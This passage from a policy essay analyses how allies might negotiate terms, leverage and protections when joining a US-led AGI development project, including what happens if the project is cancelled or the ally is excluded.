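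The example leaves out interest and any profit the ally hoped to make. It also assumes that benefits arrive promptly after year five and that the terms do not affect the chance of cancellation. In practice, an ally that supplied something the project needed might make cancellation, or at least its own removal, less likely.

### Could an ally ask for too much?

However, Washington could leave out an ally that insisted on escrow, export licences and a termination reserve, and accept one that did not. Others might take that ally's place while it negotiated, much as Italy made its own deal with NASA while ESA was still preparing to negotiate.

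Whether an ally could get such terms depends on how easily the project could replace what the ally offers. Cash is the easiest to replace. The United States is investing more than US$17.5 billion in its own submarine industry, so Australia's US$3 billion is about one-seventh of the combined total. In an AGI project that cost $1 trillion, $2 billion a year would matter far less. By contrast, the Netherlands could ask for a great deal while the project still needed Dutch chip-making machines.

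A country can also have more leverage in one part of a deal than in another. The United States could replace Australia's money but not its naval base near Perth, where American submarines are due to begin rotating through in 2027. Australia might have obtained better terms on its payments by making access to the base depend on them. An ally in an AGI project could similarly make access to a site with abundant power depend on the terms for its cash, or negotiate jointly with countries that control scarcer supplies.

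A country with little to offer should start by asking for the terms that require the least from Washington. These include keeping title to its own data centre, paying in instalments and regaining the freedom to build its own models if the project ends. It could leave countries with more influence to ask for the termination reserve.

An ally might also be right to join on poor terms. In the example, the project has a 44.4 percent chance of surviving all five years. If the benefits come only at the end, the ally breaks even on average when a finished project is worth about $14.7 billion to it. At that value, a 44.4 percent chance of a $4.7 billion gain offsets the expected loss of $2.1 billion. An ally that expected AGI to be worth several times its contribution could reasonably accept the risk if it also believed it would receive its share.

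### If the project succeeds and shuts the ally out

Most of these terms would not protect an ally if the United States built AGI and then refused to share it. No termination payment would be owed, because nobody would have terminated the project. The ally could ask for a clause that also covered loss of access, but a refund of its $10 billion would be small compared with a share of a system worth trillions.

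A promise tied to the project's aim would formally cover this case, but the ally would have no practical way to enforce it, especially if the system gave the United States a large military or economic advantage. Supplying something the project needs would give the ally leverage only until the project had bought enough chips or found a domestic supplier. Money in escrow would give the ally no leverage over a successful project, which could do without the last instalment.

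An ally would keep a data centre built at home, but the finished system would not be in it unless Washington had agreed to run it there. A funded alternative would help only if the ally's own team was close enough to catch up. Otherwise the ally would have some capable researchers and a model several generations behind.

Benefits delivered every year would best limit an ally's loss if the deal were cancelled, because the ally would keep what it had already gained from earlier models and from its researchers' work inside the project. What British scientists had learned at Los Alamos helped Britain build its own bomb after Congress ended its access, but that still took six years, and an ally might not have that long to catch up on AGI.

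To protect itself against exclusion, an ally would need control over the system before it was finished, such as a working copy on its own soil or a veto over how the United States used it. Washington would be very reluctant to grant either.
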